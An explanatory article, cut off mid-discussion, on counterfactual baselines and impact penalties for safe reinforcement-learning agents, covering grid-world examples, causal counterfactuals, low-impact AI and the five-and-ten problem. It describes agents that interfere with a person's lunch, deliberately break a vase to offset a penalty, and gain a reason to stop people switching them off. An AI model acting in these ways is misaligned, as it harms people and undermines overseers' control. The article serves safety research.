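# Counterfactual baselines in the design of safe agents

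## Judging an action by what would otherwise have happened

A counterfactual baseline is a description of what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently. Designers of artificial agents judge an agent's actions by comparing their outcome with such a baseline, most often one in which the agent does nothing, and attributing the difference to the agent. The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers there have used it to discourage agents from doing damage that their tasks do not require, and to define what it means for an agent to harm someone.

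*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that recur in this literature. In one, a robot must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and on the shortest path stands a vase that will break if the robot walks into it. In the other, a robot must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Each robot does something irreversible if it maximises only the reward for its task. Most people would object only to the broken vase, because the first robot could have reached point B without breaking it by taking slightly longer. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes but that its task does not require.

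Two years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had used the vase to show how hard it is to list every side effect that should be penalised. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to think of each such accident beforehand and set a penalty for it. If the designer leaves something out, an agent that maximises reward may wreck it for a tiny gain on the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969: to specify an action fully, one must also specify everything that the action leaves unchanged. In practice designers patch the reward after each unpleasant surprise, which is slow and gives no protection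 against damage that nobody has yet seen or foreseen.

Comparing two futures is an attempt to do without a list of side effects to avoid. The designer compares the room after the robot has crossed it with the room as it would be if the robot had stayed put, and penalizes the robot for any difference. Nobody has to think of the socket in advance. But this method presumes that change is bad. Amodei and colleagues defend the presumption by arguing that the present state of things may already reflect human preferences, so a disruption will on average make matters worse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accept it as a coarse approximation but note a drawback: if a robot found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would discourage that too.

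### The penalised reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r$, a transition function $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At time step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

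A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest possible value. To compare actions with inaction, Krakovna and colleagues add a special action, the noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. During a noop, everything except the agent carries on, so conveyor belts keep moving and people keep eating their lunch.

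With these pieces in place, a designer can subtract an impact penalty from the task reward, so that at each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, for instance the room as it was at the start or as it would be after a run of noops. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the gap between the actual state and the baseline state as a number. The weight $\beta$ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation. A designer can choose each of the three separately, which helps in diagnosing misbehaviour. Krakovna and colleagues trace some kinds of misbehaviour to the baseline and others to the deviation measure.

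A designer could also forbid any deviation from the baseline outright. Safety criteria are often constraints of this kind, and they work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but they are too rigid as a general rule. For example, a robot forbidden to do anything irreversible could not break eggs to make an omelette, however much someone wanted one.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect of the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose that the robot in the room earns 10 for reaching point B and loses 1 for every step. The path through the vase takes 4 steps and the way around it takes 6. The kitchen robot earns 20 for making a three-egg omelette and nothing if it stands idle. Let $d$ be the number of things now broken that would be whole if the robot had done nothing. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and apply the penalty $\beta d$ once, to the final state. The total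 reward is then $6 - \beta$ for the path through the vase, 4 for the way around it, and $20 - 3\beta$ for the omelette.

| Weight β | Through the vase | Round the vase | Omelette | Standing idle in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | −4 | 4 | −10 | 0 |

The robot goes around the vase once $\beta$ exceeds 2, the reward it loses by taking two extra steps. The kitchen robot keeps cooking until $\beta$ reaches about 6.7, the reward per broken egg. Any weight between 2 and 6.7 therefore produces the right behavior in both cases. It also discourages waste, because at $\beta = 4$ carelessly breaking a fourth egg adds a penalty of 4 and no reward.

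The calculation distinguishes the eggs from the vase only by how much the robot loses by sparing each, which is 20 for the eggs and 2 for the vase. It does not account for whether breaking either one is necessary. If these values change, the distinction can fail. Suppose the omelette is worth only 5. The robot will then cook only if $\beta$ is below about 1.7, and if it also has to pass the vase on its way to the stove, no single weight makes it both cook and take the detour.

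Lindner and colleagues report a similar warning from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who found that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps may skip the range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score. They computed the score with a separate function, hidden from the agent, that represented the designer's true preferences. This is fair in a test of the method, but in practice a designer who had such a function could use it as the reward and would need no penalty. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, whose method rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible, gives a more practical rule, which is to use the highest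 weight at which the agent still completes its task. In the cheap omelette example, though, even this rule would pick a weight just under 1.7, and the vase would break.

### Intervening and looking back

No sensor can record "the room as it would have been", but structural causal models provide a way to define it. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four components: background variables that the model does not explain, variables that it does explain, an equation for each explained variable that computes its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

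The vase fits into a very small model. Let $A = 1$ if the robot takes the short path and $A = 0$ if it does nothing. Let $Y = 1$ if the vase ends up broken. There are two background variables, independent of each other. $D = 1$ means that a draught strong enough to topple the vase blows through the room, which has probability 1/5. $B = 1$ means that the vase stands close enough to the path for the robot to catch it, which has probability 1/2. (In the earlier sums the robot always hit the vase; here it may miss.) The robot's program sets $A$ without regard to either. The equation for the vase is

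$$Y = \max(D,\; A \cdot B)$$

An intervention, written $do(A = 0)$ or $do(A = 1)$, replaces the equation for $A$ with a constant and leaves everything else unchanged. If the robot does nothing, only the draught can break the vase, so the probability of a broken vase is 1/5. If the robot crosses, the vase survives only when there is no draught and the robot misses it, which has probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, so the vase breaks with probability 3/5. Both figures are predictions of what will happen if the robot takes a given action.

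Suppose that the robot has crossed and the vase is broken. Whether the vase would have broken anyway is a counterfactual question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) puts such questions at the top of a three-level hierarchy. The bottom level is association, or what one observation reveals about another, and the middle level is intervention. Counterfactuals start from what did happen and concern what would have happened otherwise, which is calculated in three steps.

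1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the background. Before anyone looked, the four combinations of $D$ and $B$ had probabilities 0.4 (no draught, robot misses), 0.4 (no draught, robot hits), 0.1 (draught, robot misses) and 0.1 (draught, robot hits). The broken vase rules out the combination in which there was no draught and the robot missed. Of the remaining 0.6, the draught accounts for 0.2, so its probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3.
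2. Action: replace the equation for $A$ by $A = 0$.
3. Prediction: compute $Y$ in the altered model with the updated background. Without the robot, $Y = D$, and the vase would have broken with probability 1/3.

The answer is 1/3 rather than 1/5 because the broken vase is some evidence of a draught. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, work through a similar case in which a commuter stuck in traffic wonders about the other route. Under an intervention that puts the commuter on the other route, that route is clear with probability 1/4. Conditioning on the jam as well lowers the probability to 1/6, since a jam on one road makes it more likely that traffic was bad everywhere that day. In both examples, the background stays the same across the actual and imagined worlds, and only the equation for the action changes.

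Answers at the different levels can differ much more than this. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug for a disease to which some patients have a natural resistance. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and physicians prescribe the drug mostly to patients who show it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so the drug seems to work. But if everybody were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. The drug does harm on average, and it looked good only because most of the people who took it were resistant. Of the patients who died without the drug, about 2% would have survived if they had taken it. This is far below 25% because nearly all of these patients lacked the resistance.

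No trial can check that 2%, since nobody can go back and treat the patients who died. The figure depends on the model's equations. Hardt and Recht point out that two models can have the same causal graph, behave identically under every intervention and still imply different answers to a counterfactual question. Answering a counterfactual question therefore takes more knowledge of the world than predicting the effect of an intervention.

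An agent choosing its next action has no evidence yet of that action's outcome, and as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes, the three-step procedure without abduction answers an interventional question. Traffic prediction for self-driving cars shows how this differs from a counterfactual question. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) separates "direct prediction", which uses the history up to a moment and an alternative manoeuvre, from counterfactual prediction, which also uses the recording of what followed. Only the recording shows how the other road users actually moved, and the counterfactual keeps those movements fixed.

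Impact penalties don't clearly belong to either kind, because they compare a state that has come about with one that has not, and a designer can generate the missing state in either direction. The direction makes no difference in a world without chance, and the 2018 experiments used simple grid worlds with a perfect model to compute what a noop would do. It can matter when chance is involved. Suppose the designer obtains the baseline from a new simulation of the room, in which the draught is drawn at random again. If the robot does nothing, there is a 16% probability (1/5 × 4/5) that a draught breaks the real vase but not the simulated one, and the robot is penalized for damage it didn't cause. This penalty disappears if the simulation keeps the actual draught. It also disappears if the designer compares probabilities instead of single outcomes, an idea that Lindner and colleagues take from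 Armstrong and Levinstein. The risk to the vase is then 1/5 on both sides of the comparison if the robot does nothing, and crossing the room raises it to 3/5.

Definitions of harm are more often backward-looking, because they concern an injury to a particular person. Pearl compares counterfactual reasoning with the test in civil courts, where a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. By that test, the robot is responsible for the broken vase, because the vase would otherwise have survived with probability 2/3.

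## What it means to suppose that the agent had not acted

The model of the vase has an equation for the robot's action, so a designer can simply replace it with "do nothing". An agent at work in the open world comes with no such model. Its designers must decide which event to imagine away, and what else about the world would change with it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose the event of switching the agent on. They were thinking of very powerful agents with simple goals, such as a spam filter that could do its job perfectly by shutting down the internet. They give the agent the utility

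$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight, like $\beta$ earlier. They put an upper limit on $u$, fairly easy to approach, and none on $R$. Once the filter has caught nearly all the spam, further effort earns it almost nothing, while the penalty can go on growing.

### A signal that might not arrive

The agent switches on only if a signal arrives through a wire. The wire passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure $\neg X$. The baseline is the world given $\neg X$. The designers can make $\neg X$ as unlikely as they like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is, as long as it is possible. So they can be almost sure of getting a working agent and still have a baseline. They also seal the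 agent in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the agent's decisions.

The world with the agent will differ physically from the world without it, whatever the agent does. A running computer moves particles that would otherwise have been elsewhere, and the differences spread and grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an agent that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They do not want to count this as high impact, since many trivial things could have swung such an election and nobody could have predicted that this breakfast would. They therefore compare the probabilities of futures and ignore differences too fine to matter.

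One way to do this is coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of variables. The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. If $V_w$ stands for the values of all these variables in world $w$, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such set of values:

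$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

If the vase is the only variable, $R$ is 3/5 − 1/5 = 2/5 for a robot that will cross the room once it is switched on. The list of variables is long so that an agent can hardly gain much power without disturbing at least one of them. The list has to work before the agent gains that power, because an agent that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value it liked. The designers must also leave out variables tied directly to the switch, such as the agent's own electricity consumption.

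The maximum is a weak test when there are many possible sets of values. Suppose that without the agent the future would take one of a thousand forms, all equally likely, and that with the agent it would take one of a thousand entirely different forms, also equally likely. No probability changes by more than 0.001, so $R$ is 0.001, although the agent has replaced every possible future. Adding up the changes would give 2, the highest possible sum. The formula does detect an agent that steers the world into one particular state, which is perhaps the more likely danger. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, but do not develop any.

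Their next measure concerns how much it matters to know whether the agent is on. They take a large set of utility functions $u'$, broad enough to cover whatever people may care about, and a large set of facts $\mathcal{F}$ compatible with both worlds. The penalty is the largest difference that $X$ makes to any expected utility, given any selection $S$ of those facts:

$$R = \max_{u',\, S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

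The arrangement of air molecules doesn't affect this measure if no utility function in the set depends on it. But someone has to choose the set, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving that to the agent itself or to another superintelligence.

A third measure treats low impact as being undetectable. If no trace remains of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen data about the world as it is, say, fifty years after the switch. They ask what fraction of all the data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours one answer, on or off, by a factor of ten. An agent that remakes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small fraction is enough. (Their formula sets $R$ equal to this fraction, but a penalty would have to fall as the fraction rises.)

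One weakness of this baseline is that people would react to a failed start. In *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015), Armstrong suggests that people who had just seen a one-in-a-million failure might conclude that their whole picture of the world is wrong and behave wildly, or they might feel embarrassed and switch the agent on again. Either reaction would make the baseline misleading. If people panicked, the agent would have the least "impact" by bringing about whatever the panic would have caused. If they restarted it, the baseline would include the agent, starting a few minutes late, and most of the damage it does.

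Armstrong's remedy is to put a second obstacle in the wire, ahead of the one that almost never blocks the signal. The new obstacle blocks the signal 1% of the time, and people cannot tell which of the two stopped it. If the original obstacle blocks one signal in a million, the new one causes about 9,999 out of 10,000 failures. People would therefore treat any failure as the common kind, and since that has a 1% chance of happening, they can plan for it, for instance by committing in advance not to try again at once. The agent uses the rare failure as its baseline, and people in that world behave as if the common one had occurred, provided they keep the commitment.

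Such an agent may be of no use even with a lower $\mu$, because the mere news that it had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Every action would then have a large impact, so the agent could only do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the effects that the designers want. If the agent's job is to send a message $O$, they install a device that sends a random message when the agent is off, and they compare $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ with $P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)$. The message is the same in both cases, so its consequences don't count as impact. This stops the agent from acting in other ways, but it doesn't prevent harm from the message itself.

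A safer version takes the result as given instead of the message. Suppose that the agent recommends one of a thousand stocks, and that a stock is picked at random if the agent is off. A year later, people announce whether the chosen stock has beaten all the others. The agent must have a low impact given an announcement that it has, which would have a probability of 1/1000 if the agent were off. The agent can make success much more likely, but the world after a success must resemble one in which the random pick happened to win.

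Two low-impact agents can also share a task that would have too large an impact for either to do alone. For example, to aim a laser at an asteroid and deflect it, one agent computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each agent is required to have a low impact only on the assumption that the other is off. The laser would then miss, so giving the right coordinate would change little. In fact both agents are on, and the laser hits. This method fails if the agents can move around and notice each other.

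All of these comparisons use ordinary conditional probability. Armstrong and Levinstein chose it for simplicity, and they mention that a designer more interested in what $X$ causes might prefer a causal or subjunctive supposition. The choice hardly matters with their wire, because the gas blocks the signal at random. A failure is therefore not evidence of anything else about the world, and conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening to cause it. If the signal failed mostly during power cuts, however, conditioning on a failure would put a power cut into the baseline, and the agent would have a reason to keep the power off. Intervening to block the signal would not add a power cut to the baseline.

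### Disregarding the brawl

Armstrong compares four kinds of supposition in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, using the example of a juror. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM was in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that his conviction for the brawl is spent and that the jury must act as if he had not been in it. A juror who wants to obey has to decide what to imagine.

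On the causal reading, the juror sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and cuts it off from its causes, while still believing everything seen and heard in court. The juror must then find another explanation for why the journalist mentioned a brawl and why the judge told the jury to ignore it. The best one left may be a conspiracy that pressured them both to frame RM. Conspirators would not need to frame him if he were guilty, so the juror acquits him, which is not what the judge meant.

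The result also depends on which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Suppose that RM has a tattoo of the Montague gang, and that every member of the gang took part in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, cutting the arrow between them leaves the juror believing that RM is a member, that all members took part and that RM did not. If the brawl was instead an initiation ceremony, membership is an effect of it, and a different arrow is cut.

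On the evidential reading, the juror simply conditions on RM not having been in the brawl, and cuts no arrows. The juror still needs the conspiracy, and must now explain the tattoo too. Perhaps a mad tattooist tattoos people in their sleep. If such things happen in the town, RM may well be innocent.

The conspiracy arises because the juror removes the brawl first and then tries to explain the evidence. The three-step procedure for counterfactuals reverses this order. The juror would explain the evidence first, then remove the brawl, and then work out what the journalist would say without it. There would be no outburst to explain, but the tattoo would remain if gang membership came before the brawl.

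On the closest-world reading, the juror also gives up some of the observations. The juror imagines a world in which the journalist and the judge said nothing of the kind and RM has no tattoo, but which otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one. The juror knows this world is not real, but it is an ordinary world that requires no conspirators. To program an agent to do the same, a designer would need a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later.

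It is harder to suppose that the brawl never happened if the juror is an old friend of RM who watched him plan it and has videos of it. The juror would have to remove a large part of their own past. Armstrong compares this to supposing that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, which is easy for most people but hard for a palaeontologist who has spent a career on evidence that it was 66 million. He suggests reasoning from the closest model in which one is not an expert, so that the friend thinks like a juror who has never met RM.

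Which model is closest depends on the purpose of the supposition. If a television commentator gave the figure of 55 million years, the purpose may be to imagine that the commentator is reliable, and the geology is irrelevant. If the purpose is to imagine palaeontologists hiding the true date, an expert has to set aside what they know about how palaeontologists behave. In a trial, the purpose is fairness to the accused.

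An agent that has been running for an hour is in much the same position as the juror. Its camera has recorded its own arm moving boxes. If it supposes that it was never switched on but keeps the recording, it has to invent somebody else who moved them. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by conditioning a prior probability distribution that does not yet include the agent's observations. But the baseline then also lacks useful things the agent has learned since, such as that there was a draught. An impact penalty is meant to isolate what the agent caused, which is a reason to keep the draught in the baseline.

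### Five dollars or ten

The juror only has to imagine that somebody else had not acted, whereas an agent choosing between actions has to imagine its own conduct being different. If the agent knows its own program, it may be able to work out what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so every other action has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on any of those other actions are undefined.

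Allowing some randomness in the agent's choice does not help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes the worse of two actions and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and ought to pay a large sum to be reset, so the better action looks worse than the other.

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can go wrong in this way even if it relies on strict proof. The agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take \$5 I get $x$, and if I take \$10 I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes \$5. Otherwise it takes \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take \$5 I get \$5, and if I take \$10 I get nothing".

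1. Suppose that a proof of $P$ exists and is short enough to find. The agent finds it and takes \$5.
2. It then gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It does not take \$10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because it can examine the agent's program.
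5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. So there is a proof of $P$, and given enough time the agent finds it and takes \$5.

The agent has correctly proved that if it takes \$10 it gets nothing, but this is true only because it does not take \$10. Researchers call such a conclusion a spurious counterfactual. The agent cannot correct it from experience, since it never takes the \$10 and sees what happens.

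*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by Vladimir Slepnev, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and gives a concrete case in which an agent receives a misleading but valid proof, checks it and acts on it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything.)

An agent that occasionally chose at random would get some experience of every action. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a consistent policy. A security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, whereas nobody would hire a guard known to steal regularly.

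Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether its proof system can prove that it will not take some action, and if so it takes that action immediately. A system that proves only truths can then never prove that the agent will refuse the \$10. Without that proof, the agent cannot derive "if I take \$10 I get nothing", and it takes the \$10. The model requires an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in every case.

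*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious conclusions can still arise indirectly. Suppose that an agent always pictures a number before choosing it, and that a brain scan shows it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts the scan, and anything follows from a contradiction. This seems to be a problem only for agents that search a limited number of proofs. A contradiction derived from choosing 10 is a proof that the agent will not choose 10, and an agent with an oracle would find that proof and choose 10.

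Another idea was to distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent whose first action yields 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while its other action yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if it can prove in arithmetic that doing so yields 10. It cannot prove this, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But there is a fairly short proof that the first action would yield 0, although practically every mathematician believes that it would yield 10.

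In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes learning counterfactuals from the agent's past actions. Predictors forecast the outcome of each possible action, and they gain or lose influence according to how well they did on the actions the agent actually took. The scheme never tests their predictions about actions the agent never takes, and Benson-Tilsen expects that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

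Soares and Fallenstein would change the output of the agent's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. They illustrate this with two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, changing one program's output alone gives that program an expected $2p$ for cooperating and $2p + 1$ for defecting, so it defects. But identical programs must act alike, so the real choice is between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein concede that it is not yet clear how to represent such logical connections in a graph, or how to update the graph after changing one of its nodes. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar objection to a later theory, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical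 function has a different output from its real one, without explaining how to calculate what would follow.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes a simpler proposal. The agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate an action at one of them, it considers a copy of itself that takes the action as soon as it reaches the decision with that number. This supposition does not contradict the agent's knowledge of its own program, since the copy runs a different program.

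The noop works in much the same way. An agent that finds its baseline by feeding a noop into a model of the world, as in the grid-world experiments, doesn't have to work out what would be true if its own program chose to do nothing. A machine can also actually be off for a moment for reasons unrelated to its program, just as a signal can fail in a wire.

This works only if nothing else depends on the agent's program. Suppose ten identical robots are emptying the wrong warehouse. If one of them does nothing, the other nine still finish the job, so each robot seems to have had almost no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein foresee that several low-impact agents could have a large impact together, and they suggest making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist, which they call a patch. A baseline in which all ten robots stop would measure the whole effect, but the designer would then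 have to decide how similar another program must be for the baseline to stop it too.

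## Comparing with the start, with inaction, and with one skipped action

A noop settles what it means for an agent to do nothing for one time step. A designer who wants a baseline must also decide when the agent is supposed to have stopped acting. Let $s_t$ be the actual state of the world after $t$ steps, and let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state after $t$ steps if the agent had acted as it really did for $k$ steps and then taken only noops. In this notation, which Krakovna and colleagues use in their 2018 paper, the usual choices for the baseline state $s'_t$ are:

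- the starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- the inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only noops since the start;
- the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken a noop instead of its last action.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it when they revised their paper.

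The inaction baseline differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's world in which the agent never switches on. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot standing idle in a doorway blocks it, and the inaction baseline includes that effect.

A vase on a conveyor belt shows how the baselines come apart. Krakovna and colleagues built this scene as a grid world, a simulated room in which the agent moves one square at a time. *Conveyor Belt*, which documents a later re-implementation, gives the layout. The belt is four squares long and carries the vase one square to the right after each of the agent's moves. The vase breaks when it reaches the square beyond the belt. The agent can push it off the belt with its second move. Suppose that the agent does so, walks round to the other side, pushes the vase back onto the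 belt with its seventh move and lets it break. The vase is then in these places:

| Step | Real world | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square 2 | square 1 | square 2 | square 2 |
| 2 | off the belt | square 1 | square 3 | square 3 |
| 3 | off the belt | square 1 | square 4 | off the belt |
| 4 to 6 | off the belt | square 1 | broken | off the belt |
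| 7 | square 3 | square 1 | broken | off the belt |
| 8 | square 4 | square 1 | broken | square 4 |
| 9 onwards | broken | square 1 | broken | broken |

(At step 7 the agent pushes the vase onto square 2, and the belt at once carries it to square 3.)

Under the starting-state baseline, every change since the start is attributed to the agent, whatever caused it. Turner and colleagues note that this includes the moving hands of a clock. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is held responsible for every difference its conduct has made so far, including other people's responses to it. The unbroken vase at steps 4 to 6 is such a difference. Under the stepwise baseline, only the effects of the latest action count, so the rescue of the vase no longer counts by step 3.

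### Saving the sushi

The starting-state baseline works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues designed the Sushi grid world to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, a task unrelated to the sushi. It can leave the dish alone or move it off the belt by stepping into its square. Both routes to the goal take the same number of steps.

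Suppose the agent receives a single penalty of $\beta$ if the dish is whole in one world and eaten in the other. With the starting-state baseline, the agent reasons as follows.

1. The dish was whole at the start, so the baseline always contains a whole dish.
2. If the agent leaves the belt alone, the person eats the sushi. The real world then differs from the baseline, and the agent ends up with $50 - \beta$.
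3. If the agent moves the dish off the belt, the dish stays whole and the agent keeps the full 50.

However small $\beta$ is, the agent does best by depriving the person of lunch, because it then avoids a penalty for something the person would have done. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from the default course of events for a reason other than its task.

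The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in that baseline too. The stepwise baseline also removes it. If the agent has left the belt alone so far, skipping its latest step towards the goal would not have saved the sushi, so the agent gets no penalty when the person eats it.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In the Vase grid world, the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Let the penalty be $\beta$ for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

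1. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken at step 4. From then on, the baseline contains a broken vase.
2. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2 and collects its 50. From step 4 it pays $\beta$ at every step, because the real vase is whole.
3. If it stays put, it pays for 17 steps and ends up with $50 - 17\beta$.
4. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks at step 9 and the two worlds match again. The agent pays for only 5 steps and ends up with $50 - 5\beta$.

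The agent avoids twelve steps of penalty by destroying the vase it was rewarded for saving. This is offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier action to return to the baseline. Raising the weight $\beta$ does not fix this, because once $\beta$ exceeds 10, the agent does better by never rescuing the vase.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, rather than a value to judge performance against. But the penalty pulls the agent towards the baseline even when the baseline is worse than the present state.

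Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write task rewards. Designers reward the event that signals success, here the vase leaving the belt, but not the consequences that made the task worth doing, so the agent treats those consequences like any other deviation. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. If the agent earned $r$ at each step while the vase was whole, breaking it would save $\beta$ per step but lose $r$, so the agent would leave it alone whenever $r$ was greater than $\beta$.

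Lindner and colleagues see several drawbacks in this approach. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore other damage that comes with finishing the task. Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Offsetting can also become more harmful with time. Suppose a robot put up a shelf last year and its owners have since filled it with books. The inaction baseline contains no shelf, so the robot has a reason to take it down. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns that undoing old changes may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on those changes.

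### Skipping one action

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives no further penalty for a shelf that is already up. Turner and colleagues prefer this baseline because it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for one action and never penalizes it for doing nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline for the next step also has it off the belt, so the agent has no continuing penalty to escape.

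Naiff and Goel observe that comparing with inaction from now on also requires only a causal prediction, whereas the inaction baseline requires a counterfactual about the past.

But comparing $s_t$ directly with $s_t^{(t-1)}$ misses delayed effects. At step 7 in the table, the agent has just put the vase back on the belt. The vase is whole both in the actual state and in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty. At step 9 the vase breaks. Skipping the ninth action would not have saved it, so it breaks in the baseline too, and the agent again receives no penalty. For the same reason, an agent could drop a vase from a tall building without penalty, an example that Krakovna and colleagues give in 2020.

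The remedy is to compare the predicted futures of the two states. An inaction rollout from a state is the sequence of states that follows if the agent takes only noops from then on. In the rollout from the real state $s_t$ at step 7, the vase is on square 3, then on square 4, then broken. In the rollout from the baseline state $s'_t$, the vase stays safely on the floor.

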